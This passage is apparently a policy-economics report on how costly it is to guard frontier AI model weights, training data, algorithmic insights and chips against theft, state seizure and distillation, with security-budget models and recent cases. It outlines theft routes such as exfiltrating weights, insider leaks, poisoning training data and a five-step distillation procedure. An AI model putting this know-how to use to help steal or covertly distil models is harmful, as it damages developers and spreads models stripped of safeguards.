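# The cost of defending valuable AI assets against theft and expropriation

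## What AI assets are worth guarding, and how can they be lost?

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spend very large sums to build their most capable models, known as frontier models. Most of what they end up with is information, which is easy to copy. A company that wants to stay the only user of what it has built must therefore defend it against thieves, and sometimes against governments with the legal power to take it. The defence cost of an AI asset is everything its holder (whoever controls it, usually a company but possibly a state) gives up to keep it, including money, staff, speed, sales and independence. If AI assets became one of the main forms of wealth for people and states, this cost would influence who could own them at all.

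### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities. Training adjusts them, across thousands of chips, until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the finished file can run the model. Training data are the text, code, images and worked examples the model learns from. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make training or running models better or cheaper, from the basic design of a model to a trick for cleaning data. Computing hardware means the specialised chips that do the arithmetic and the data centres that house and power them.

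Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and the weights are the end product of that investment. For hardware, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts developers' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Insights are harder to price. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, so a year of better methods did roughly as much as tripling the number of chips. The estimate covers the whole field, including published research, so no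 single company's secrets account for all of the gain.

As things to guard, the four have little in common:

| Asset | Size | Copies | People who need it | How it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Terabytes | Few in training, many once the model serves customers | Many use the model, few need the whole file | Over a network or on a drive |
| Training data | Terabytes | Often public, or still with the seller | Data and training staff | Over a network or on a drive |
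| Algorithmic insights | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Laptops, documents, messages, memories | Researchers, engineers, often managers | In conversation |
| Computing hardware | Racks and whole buildings | None | Staff on site | By lorry, if at all |

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives two reasons for concentrating on weights, one of which is the damage their theft could do. A thief who has the weights doesn't need the computing power, data and methods required to rebuild the model from scratch. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough chips to run it. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

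RAND's other reason is that weights have features that help the defender, mainly their size. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a thief could copy them out of the building in under half an hour. If hardware at the building's edge limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copy takes about six months, which gives the defenders time to notice. A one-page description of a training method, some three kilobytes long, would get through the same link in a fortieth of a second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for keeping out the most capable states, relies on this arithmetic. It calls for a physical limit on bandwidth around the rooms that hold weights, so that the file cannot leave even if other measures fail.

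Limiting access also helps. Many employees use a model every day, but anyone asking it a question needs only the answer, so engineers can build interfaces that return answers without exposing the model file.

Weights are still hard to guard, especially once a company starts selling access to the model. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, whereas serving customers puts the same unchanged file on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places. People with access are also a risk. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

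Size and limited access protect algorithmic insights much less than they protect weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who gathered the views of 20 specialists for a workshop in 2025, found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A company can prevent a whole class of break-ins by keeping weights on servers and forbidding copies on laptops. It can hardly do the same for an insight, because engineers must understand it before they can apply it, so it ends up in code, chat messages, slides for management and the memory of everyone who worked on it. A competitor may also work out part of a model's design by studying its answers and response times.

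Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 from RAND's work on model weights and added six, including drawing a researcher into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees.

For most thieves, though, a stolen insight is worth less than stolen weights. Weights can be used immediately, while a training recipe helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, or who can sell it to someone who does. Some insights also stay useful for only a few weeks. For a thief with those resources, however, an insight can be worth more than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A thief who had obtained the method before it was published could have improved every model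 it trained afterwards.

RAND considers weights easier to protect than architecture or training data, and insights far harder to contain than weights, but it does not rank all four assets. It argues that developers often never had exclusive control of their data, because they scraped it from public sources or bought it from brokers. This is less convincing for data that a developer produces itself. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival can use them for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Unlike these assets, a data centre cannot be copied, and a stolen chip is missing from its rack.

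### Copying, destruction and seizure

When a thief copies a company's model weights, the company still has them, unlike a bank robbed of its gold. The model runs as before, so customers notice nothing, and the company may not notice either. The company has lost only its position as the sole holder, which may have been most of what the weights were worth.

American courts faced this difference in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs. On his last day there, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code for the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany, then deleted the encryption program and his command history. His new employer wanted its own working system within six months, a job that usually takes a team years. A jury convicted him under two federal statutes, one of them a law against transporting stolen goods. In *United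 States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit reversed both convictions. On the stolen-goods charge, the judges reasoned that he had not taken physical control of anything or deprived Goldman of the use of its code. They did not doubt the code's value, and wrote that the system's profits "depended on no one else having it". New York's highest court considered the same upload under a state law on secret scientific material and found the evidence against him sufficient. The passage in the New York Appellate Digest (2018) reads, "Appropriation does not imply depriving another of property".

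The owner's loss from a copied model depends on what the thief does with it, whereas a stolen gold bar costs its owner the price of the bar, whoever took it. The owner loses little if the thief never uses the file. But a competitor can offer the same model to the same customers without having paid to train it, and a hostile group can strip out the safeguards and pass the model on. The thief's gain can be larger or smaller than the owner's loss. Police can return a stolen gold bar, but they cannot establish that no other copy of a stolen file exists.

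AI assets can also be sabotaged. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (no outsider can read the asset), integrity (nobody has secretly altered it) and availability (it is there when needed), and Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect all three. A state that gains little from stolen weights may still want to stop a rival from having them. It could wipe the files, damage the data centre or slip poisoned examples into the training data so that the finished model has hidden flaws. Defences against sabotage and theft can conflict. Spare copies of the weights in other buildings protect against a fire or a wiped disk, but each one is another target for a thief, and RAND advises centralising all copies on a limited number of closely watched systems. Hardware can't be backed up, so physical damage and seizure matter more for it than for the other assets.

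Theft means taking or copying an asset without the holder's consent and without legal authority. Expropriation means a state taking an asset, or control over it, by law, order or pressure. A foreign intelligence service that copies a company's model weights commits theft, while a government that orders a company under its jurisdiction to hand over its weights expropriates them.

UNCTAD's *Pink Series Sequel*, a United Nations guide to the rules that protect foreign investors, distinguishes direct from indirect takings. In a direct taking, a state acquires title to property or physically seizes it. An indirect taking permanently destroys an investment's economic value, or deprives the owner of any meaningful ability to manage, use or control it. Regulation can have similar effects without being expropriation, provided that the state acts in the public interest and does not discriminate. According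 to a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, international law allows states to take foreign investments but requires a public purpose, a basis in law, equal treatment and compensation.

A government can take control of AI models without owning them, and locks and firewalls can't prevent it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its Fable and Mythos models on national-security grounds. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the limits after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). An interruption that short would probably fail UNCTAD's test for indirect expropriation, which requires a lasting loss of value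 or a real loss of control. It was still expropriation in the wider sense of temporarily taking control, since the government decided for those weeks whether the public could use the models.

### What a holder gives up

The most visible defence costs are security software and staff, including guards, people who watch the networks, and hired attackers who test the defences. Secure buildings add to the cost. Thiergart and colleagues specify rooms shielded against radio emissions, which can reveal to an eavesdropper what a computer is doing, and entrances that stop anyone from following a colleague in. No company can build these quickly, and the draft standard concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Vetting also takes time. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers. The top tier requires interviews with both the employee and referees, and some obligations continue after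 the employee has left.

Slower work may be the largest cost of security, though no one is billed for it. The main protection for insights is compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to the part of a secret that their work needs. AI researchers often make progress by combining results from several areas, so strict compartments hinder research. To defend against the most dangerous attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage a ban on remote work, limits on travel, living quarters on site and no exceptions to the rules even when a critical system is down. Their experts argued less about whether strong security was necessary or costly than about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company.

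An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside, keeps out customers as well as spies, so the company loses sales. Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models inside the company. How much the lost sales matter depends on how much of a model's economic value comes from customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as companies approach fully automated AI research, more of that value will come from internal use than from customers, which would make the lost sales matter less.

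Concessions to a protector are the hardest part to quantify. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough, or whether it needs the government's help through classified contracts or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures may be infeasible without government support. A government that supplies clearances and intelligence is well placed to ask for concessions in return, such as early access to models or a say in who may buy them.

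A holder that faces these costs might keep its best models and methods secret and use them only internally, so that fewer people and machines come into contact with them. It might seek an alliance with a state, accepting obligations in exchange for protection it cannot buy. Or ownership might gradually centralise, if a secure site costs about the same whatever the value of the assets inside it and only a few large holders can spread that expense over enough assets.

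## Do model weights and data hold their value?

Guarding an asset for years makes sense only if it will still be worth something afterwards. People store wealth in land and gold because they hold their value. There are good reasons to expect AI to account for a large part of the world's wealth, but most of them concern chips, power stations and companies, not model weights, which lose value faster than a car does.

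### The case that AI will dominate wealth

Developers spend as though they were building something valuable. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That covers all of its computing, not just training. Investors also value AI developers highly, but a developer's market valuation isn't a price for its weights. Shareholders also get a claim on its customers, staff, chip contracts and future models, and the future models may well account for most of the valuation.

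Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that capital (everything productive other than labour) has historically earned only 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries. The share stays down because machines need people to run them, so each extra machine per worker adds less than the last. If AI and robots could do all the work, that limit would disappear, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines. Trammell and Patel expect startups built around AI to do especially well. Much of a startup's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, which favours large private investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has already risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, add that capital's share could rise a great deal even if many well-paid jobs survive AGI (artificial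 general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do).

L Rudolf L reaches a similar conclusion in his December 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He argues that money is bad at buying talent today because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often not for sale. But an AI that does research could be copied, so anyone with enough chips could run the best one.

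This argument supports owning chips more than owning weights. If everyone with enough hardware can run the star researcher, hardware is the scarce input. L Rudolf L counts factories, data centres and software all as capital, so the total could rise even if one part of it collapsed. Trammell and Patel themselves expect capital to wear out faster in an automated economy, partly because rapid progress makes old equipment obsolete sooner.

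Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, doubts that AI shares are the best thing to hold, because the computing revolution did not enrich IBM and the internet did not enrich Yahoo. It argues that even the chip designer Nvidia sells intellectual work that a superintelligence could replace, and that investors would at some point want physical capital instead. Model weights look even more vulnerable to replacement. A reader's comment under L Rudolf L's essay argues more generally that some kinds of capital will gain value while others get cheaper, and that the big question is whether property rights to them stay stable.

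### How quickly weights lose value

Replacement cost is what it would cost to build an equally capable asset from scratch today. For weights, it falls as training methods improve, even if the owner keeps the file perfectly secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving time of eight months for language models. At that rate, if a model cost C to train, a developer using current methods could match it t months later for about C × 2^(−t/8). A model that cost $1 billion would have a replacement cost of $500 million after 8 months, $125 million after 24 months, and about $5.5 million after five years.

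Newer estimates mostly match the eight-month figure or are faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The six-month figure comes from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of task that models can complete half the time, and finds that efficiency improves about 3.5 times a year. Unlike the eight-month figure, this includes post-training (the tuning after the main training run), though one key input comes from only two families of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates a 1.3-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware and a threefold gain from algorithms, or 3.9-fold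 combined.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a US institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates a much faster rate. It tracks the least training compute that any model so far had used to reach each level of ability. That minimum fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The median halving time across ability levels was 2.9 months.

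| Estimate | Gain per year | $1bn model after 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2× | $500m | $250m |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 2.8× | $354m | $125m |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | $286m | $82m |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, algorithms and hardware | 3.9× | $256m | $66m |
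| MIRI, median | about 18× | $57m | $3m |

It seems unlikely that anyone could rebuild a $1 billion model for $3 million after two years. MIRI's figure describes developers who follow the leaders, and they get help that computing costs don't include, such as published methods and, probably, the answers of stronger models.

The slower estimates have problems too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that the computing needed for a fixed ability falls several times over each year, but warns against trusting the exact numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain comes from growth in computing budgets, about 4.1 times a year for notable models, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas. In that case, weights would lose value more slowly if spending stalled. The calculation also treats the whole $1 billion as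 computing, although salaries, failed experiments and data don't fall in price at the same rate.

Meanwhile the best models keep improving. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so two years after a model's release its successors may have had 25 times as much. Customers who want the best model will have switched to a newer one, and the rest can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest American models by some months. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Once a free model matches a closed one, very few people will pay for the closed weights, whatever they cost to make, so a set of weights can earn a premium for roughly as long as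 that lag lasts.

### Does data last longer?

Proprietary data probably lose value more slowly than weights. A developer can train every new generation of models on the same medical records, expert-written solutions or logs of how people corrected an assistant's mistakes. Better training methods, if anything, make these data more useful, while existing weights get no such benefit. A rival with more chips also cannot recreate records of events it never observed.

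The argument that training data loses value as models improve is based on how training works, not on measured prices, and it applies to some data more than others. Worked solutions to school algebra help a weak model but not a strong one. Exercises that experts wrote by hand lose value once a model can write equally good ones. Data about the world that nobody can generate, such as laboratory results or a factory's sensor readings, should keep its value longest. Much of it belongs to hospitals, manufacturers and banks, not to AI developers.

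### Distillation

Suppose that a company does keep its weights safe. A rival can still get at much of what they can do through distillation. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from its outputs the student, and the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects questions and tasks in the areas where its student is weak.
2. It puts them to the teacher, through an ordinary account or a reseller, and asks for the working as well as the answer where it can. The working carries the method.
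3. It discards bad answers and turns the rest into training examples.
4. It trains the student on them. Training adjusts the student's weights so that, given the question, the teacher's answer becomes more probable.
5. It tests the student, finds what it still gets wrong, and starts again.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, traces the use of US models to train Chinese ones through more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice was attractive because one expensive query could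 be used repeatedly.

Rivals can distil a model by training on its answers, without access to the weights file. A company could therefore meet the strictest standard for weight security and still supply training data with every answer it sells. Securing the weights protects only the model's advantage over the best copy that a rival can distil.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, as AsiaOne notes, and the student model's developer still needs computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, argued that abilities acquired through distillation may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

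Generating 10 billion tokens would cost only about $50,000 at RAND's upper figure for running a model, half a cent per thousand tokens. Customers pay more than the running cost, but even at fifty times as much the bill would be $2.5 million.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 US models, according to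 CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. MiniMax reportedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so any lead that model gave Anthropic began to erode within a day. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, counting more than 16 million exchanges between them and Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

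The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. If DeepSeek's share was a few billion tokens, that data would have cost less than the training run, so the objection is weak in cash terms. The more important omission is the cost of building the models that produced the data, which DeepSeek didn't have to pay.

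Beijing rejected the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them.

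There is a separate dispute over how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counting queries can't settle this, because the count doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without them. The answer hardly matters for the value of American weights, because neither distillation nor Chinese engineering requires stealing them, so better security for the weights would not have kept the gap from narrowing.

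Developers can defend against distillation, but their customers bear part of the cost. The agencies suggested quietly giving worse answers to accounts that look like distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers and has no way to know.

### Three different values

So far "value" has mostly meant replacement cost, which is roughly what a thief saves by stealing a model instead of building it. The owner's loss depends on the value of its lead, which is the extra profit or power it gets while nobody else has anything as good.

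Suppose the $1 billion model earns its owner an extra $200 million a month until a rival matches it, which would take six months without theft. The lead is worth $1.2 billion on the day of release. If a competitor steals the weights that day and immediately starts selling the same service, the owner loses nearly all of it. If the theft comes at the end of the fifth month, the owner loses $200 million, although the thief still saves about $650 million in training costs. If it comes after the sixth month, the owner loses nothing.

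The harm a thief could do does not track either number. A model that its developer uses only internally may earn no revenue from customers but still be very dangerous if stolen by someone who wants to break into power grids. Most of that harm would fall on people other than the owner, so a company that counts only its own losses will leave most of it out (the next section considers how much this should change its security budget). The potential harm also fades, but at a different time. A theft adds a lot of danger until equally capable models are free to download, and little after that. Distillation can spread harm too. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

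The value of a lead matters most if AI automates AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is largely intellectual work, so machines may take it over relatively early. Progress could then be faster than it is now, which would make models much cheaper to replace. If the cost of matching a model halved every two months instead of every eight, the $1 billion model would cost $62.5 million to match after eight months.

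A lead of the same length would be worth much more, however. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much as the leader (2^(6/8)). If it halves every two months, the rival needs eight times as much (2^(6/2)). The model would also be doing the research, so a thief who took its weights would get the automated researchers too and could catch up almost at once. Weights would then be a very poor store of wealth, but for a few months they might be their owner's most valuable asset.

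That conclusion depends on what limits research. A thief who steals AI researchers but has few chips can't run many of them or test many of their ideas, and would fall behind again. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, much of the lead would come from the data centre's chips, which a thief can't copy the way they can copy weights.

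## How much is it rational to spend on protection?

An AI model that will be worth little in two years can still justify heavy spending on security today. Economists have two main ways to work out how much to spend. The simpler one treats the chance of an attack as fixed, much as a homeowner treats the chance of a storm. The other assumes that the attacker also has a budget and that both sides adjust their spending in response to each other. The two methods can lead to very different security budgets, especially when the likely thief is a state.

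### If the threat is fixed

Most advice on security budgets goes back to *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models a company deciding how much to add to its protection of a single set of information. The potential loss, L, is what a breach would cost the company multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the existing defences. If the company spends a further z, that chance falls to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the one before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero.

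The company gains the fall in its expected loss, minus the money it spends:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The owner of an AI asset should keep spending on protection until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens when −S′(z) × L = 1, where z is the amount spent, L is the loss if the asset is taken, and S′(z) is the rate at which the risk of that loss changes as spending rises.

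Take a company that would lose $10 billion if someone copied its newest model. Suppose that somebody is certain to try, with a 50 per cent chance of success against the present defences. Gordon and Loeb's simplest curve is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. With a at 0.01 per $1 million, the first $100 million halves the risk, the next halving costs $200 million and the one after that $400 million. Solving the condition for z, in millions of dollars:

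z = (√(avL) − 1)/a = (√50 − 1)/0.01 ≈ 607

So the company should spend about $607 million, which cuts the chance of theft from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent and the expected loss from $5 billion to $707 million. Halving the risk again would cost another $707 million and reduce the expected loss by only $354 million.

The value of a in this example is a guess, and the answer depends on it heavily:

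| Cost of the first halving of the risk | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $214 million | 2.2% |
| $100 million | $607 million | 7.1% |
| $1 billion | $1.24 billion | 22% |
| $5 billion | nothing | 50% |

As protection gets more expensive, the company spends more at first but eventually stops spending. In these cases it never spends more than a quarter of the $5 billion expected loss, which is the maximum for this curve.

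Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is a slightly higher ceiling of 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss, which holds for two families of curves. The ceiling is easiest to derive when each dollar removes the same fraction, c, of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−cz). The condition then gives z = ln(k)/c, where k = cvL. Dividing by the expected loss, vL, gives the share of that loss the company spends, ln(k)/k. This share is largest when k = e, where it equals 1/e.

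In the family of curves where Gordon and Loeb found this pattern, c shrinks towards zero as v approaches 1, so a company may do best to spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable secrets. Their example is a firm trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than the secrecy is worth. The same may be true of algorithmic insights that hundreds of employees know. With $10 billion at stake and the curve S = v^(0.01z + 1), the best budget is $3.4 billion if v is 98 per cent and nothing if v is 99 per cent, though no company knows its vulnerability that precisely.

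*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the 37 per cent rule to the cost of controlling AI agents, and classes spending more than about a third of the expected harm as over-insurance. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to a much wider set of curves.

It doesn't hold for every curve, though. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who replaced steadily diminishing returns with other patterns, including an S-shaped curve on which early spending achieves little. Willemson stayed closer to the original assumptions. He used S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending b removes all the risk, and showed that the best spending can approach half of the expected loss. It can approach all of the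 expected loss if we drop the technical requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous. In the extreme case, the curve is a straight line and every dollar up to b removes the same amount of risk, so a company that finds the first dollar worth spending will also find the last one worth spending, even if b is only just below the expected loss.

Strong protection for weights probably looks more like these counterexamples than like a smooth curve, because a partial air gap protects very little. Gordon and Loeb say their ceiling depends on having no fixed costs. Suppose the company in the example has to pay for a secure building before its $607 million does any good. The building would be worth having at any price up to about $3.7 billion, at which point total spending would be 86 per cent of the expected loss. So the 37 per cent rule makes sense for a company adding to its existing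 security, but not for one deciding whether to build a new kind of facility.

### If the thief responds

An intelligence service can adapt its plans to what a company has done. In a contest model, an owner and a thief each spend to raise their chance of holding a prize. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, which means spending money to capture wealth instead of creating it. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes his formula as the workhorse of the field. If the owner spends d and the thief spends t, the theft succeeds with probability t/(t + d).

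Suppose the owner would lose L, the thief would gain G, and each picks a budget without seeing the other's. Each side stops where its last dollar is worth a dollar:

owner: L × t/(t + d)² = 1

thief: G × d/(t + d)² = 1

Dividing the second condition by the first gives t/d = G/L, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting back gives d = L²G/(L + G)² and t = LG²/(L + G)², and the theft succeeds with probability G/(L + G).

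An owner who would lose $10 billion, facing a thief who would gain $2 billion, spends about $1.39 billion on protection. The thief spends about $0.28 billion and succeeds one time in six. The owner's spending and its expected loss of $1.67 billion leave it about $3.06 billion worse off than in a world without thieves. The thief's expected net gain is only $56 million. If the thief would also gain $10 billion, each side spends $2.5 billion, a quarter of the prize, and the thief succeeds half the time.

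For any given thief's budget, this is the Gordon-Loeb problem again, with v = 1 and a = 1/t, except that the thief now decides how much protection a dollar buys. The curve is the same, so the owner still never spends more than a quarter of L.

Nti (1999) showed in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* that both sides spend more when the underdog (here the thief) has more to gain. When the favourite has more to lose, it spends more and the underdog spends less. An owner therefore benefits from anything that makes its asset less useful to a thief. Cheap substitutes do this because a thief gains only what the theft adds to the next best option. If a free model or distillation halved the thief's gain, G, to $1 billion, the owner could cut its budget to $826 million and the chance of theft would fall to one in eleven.

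These figures are only as reliable as the formula behind them, which was chosen partly for convenience. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two budgets instead of their ratio. A side that spends nothing still has some chance under the difference formula, but under the ratio formula it is certain to lose to a side that spends anything. The ratio formula also has an exponent for how decisive spending is. The example sets this exponent at 1, and with equal stakes each side's budget rises in proportion to it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of any of these formulas.

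### Cheap attacks and weak copies

The example charges the thief full price for its tools, but a state has usually paid for them already. RAND warns against judging security by what an attack would cost from scratch, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. States build up such capabilities and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less. In the contest model, the effect of a discount looks like this, with the same stakes of $10 billion and $2 billion:

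| Thief's price per unit of attack | Owner spends | Thief spends | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | $1.39 billion | $0.28 billion | 17% |
| Half | $2.04 billion | $0.41 billion | 29% |
| A fifth | $2.50 billion | $0.50 billion | 50% |
| A tenth | $2.22 billion | $0.44 billion | 67% |
| A fiftieth | $0.83 billion | $0.17 billion | 91% |

Lower attack costs improve a thief's chances in the same way as a bigger stake. A state that values the weights at $2 billion and pays a fifth of the usual price to attack is as likely to succeed as a thief who values them at $10 billion and pays full price. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews similar trade-offs between "strength" and "motivation". Once the thief's discount passes a certain point, the owner spends less on protection because the money buys so little safety.

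Defence is harder when attackers have several routes to the same asset. RAND's list of routes includes stealing a less secure copy of the data, and strength against one category of attack does not carry over to the others. Suppose a company keeps ten copies of its weights and guards each one to the $607 million standard, so that each has a 7 per cent chance of theft. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 52 per cent, slightly worse than the risk to a single copy before the company spent anything. Real copies share guards, software and staff, so this calculation overstates both the cost and the independence of the risks. It still shows why reducing the number of copies can be worth more than guarding them better.

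A thief can put its whole budget into one route, while the owner has to defend them all. In the contest model, an owner who divides its budget evenly over five routes does as badly as one who defends a single route against a thief who pays 80 per cent less for the same effort.

Nobody can estimate the probabilities with much confidence. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to measure either the threat or the vulnerability, and they excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model. They also assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. A company that would go bankrupt from the loss should spend more than a risk-neutral one. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so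 estimates based on public cases will be too low.

### Deterring the thief altogether

The contest so far assumes that both sides choose their budgets at the same time. An owner may do better by building its defences first and letting the thief see them. The thief's first dollar then buys a chance of success of about 1/d, which is worth G/d dollars. Once the owner has spent as much as the thief would gain, that first dollar is worth no more than it costs, and later dollars are worth even less. In the example, a visible $2 billion of defences deters the thief completely. The owner spends more on defence than the $1.39 billion it otherwise would, but its total cost falls from $3.06 billion to $2 billion. With this formula, full deterrence is best whenever the owner stands to lose at least twice what the thief would gain.

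Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, study this possibility for property in general. They distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and look for a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on attack and claims to property are fully secure. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to spend up to the whole potential loss, and that the Gordon-Loeb budget is too small over broad ranges of vulnerability.

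Deterring states is much harder. A thief who can attack at a tenth of the usual cost gives up only when the owner has spent $20 billion, and no one would spend that to protect a model worth $10 billion. At these stakes, deterrence stops being the owner's best choice once the thief's costs fall below 40 per cent of the usual level. Deterrence also works only if the thief believes the defences are strong, but describing them in detail helps attackers get past them.

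### What if no law protects the asset?

An owner has to deter theft for as long as there is something to steal. If a thief can try again every year, the owner may need to spend $2 billion a year to guard against a single theft worth $2 billion to the thief. Eric Budish's *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) identifies the same problem in Bitcoin.

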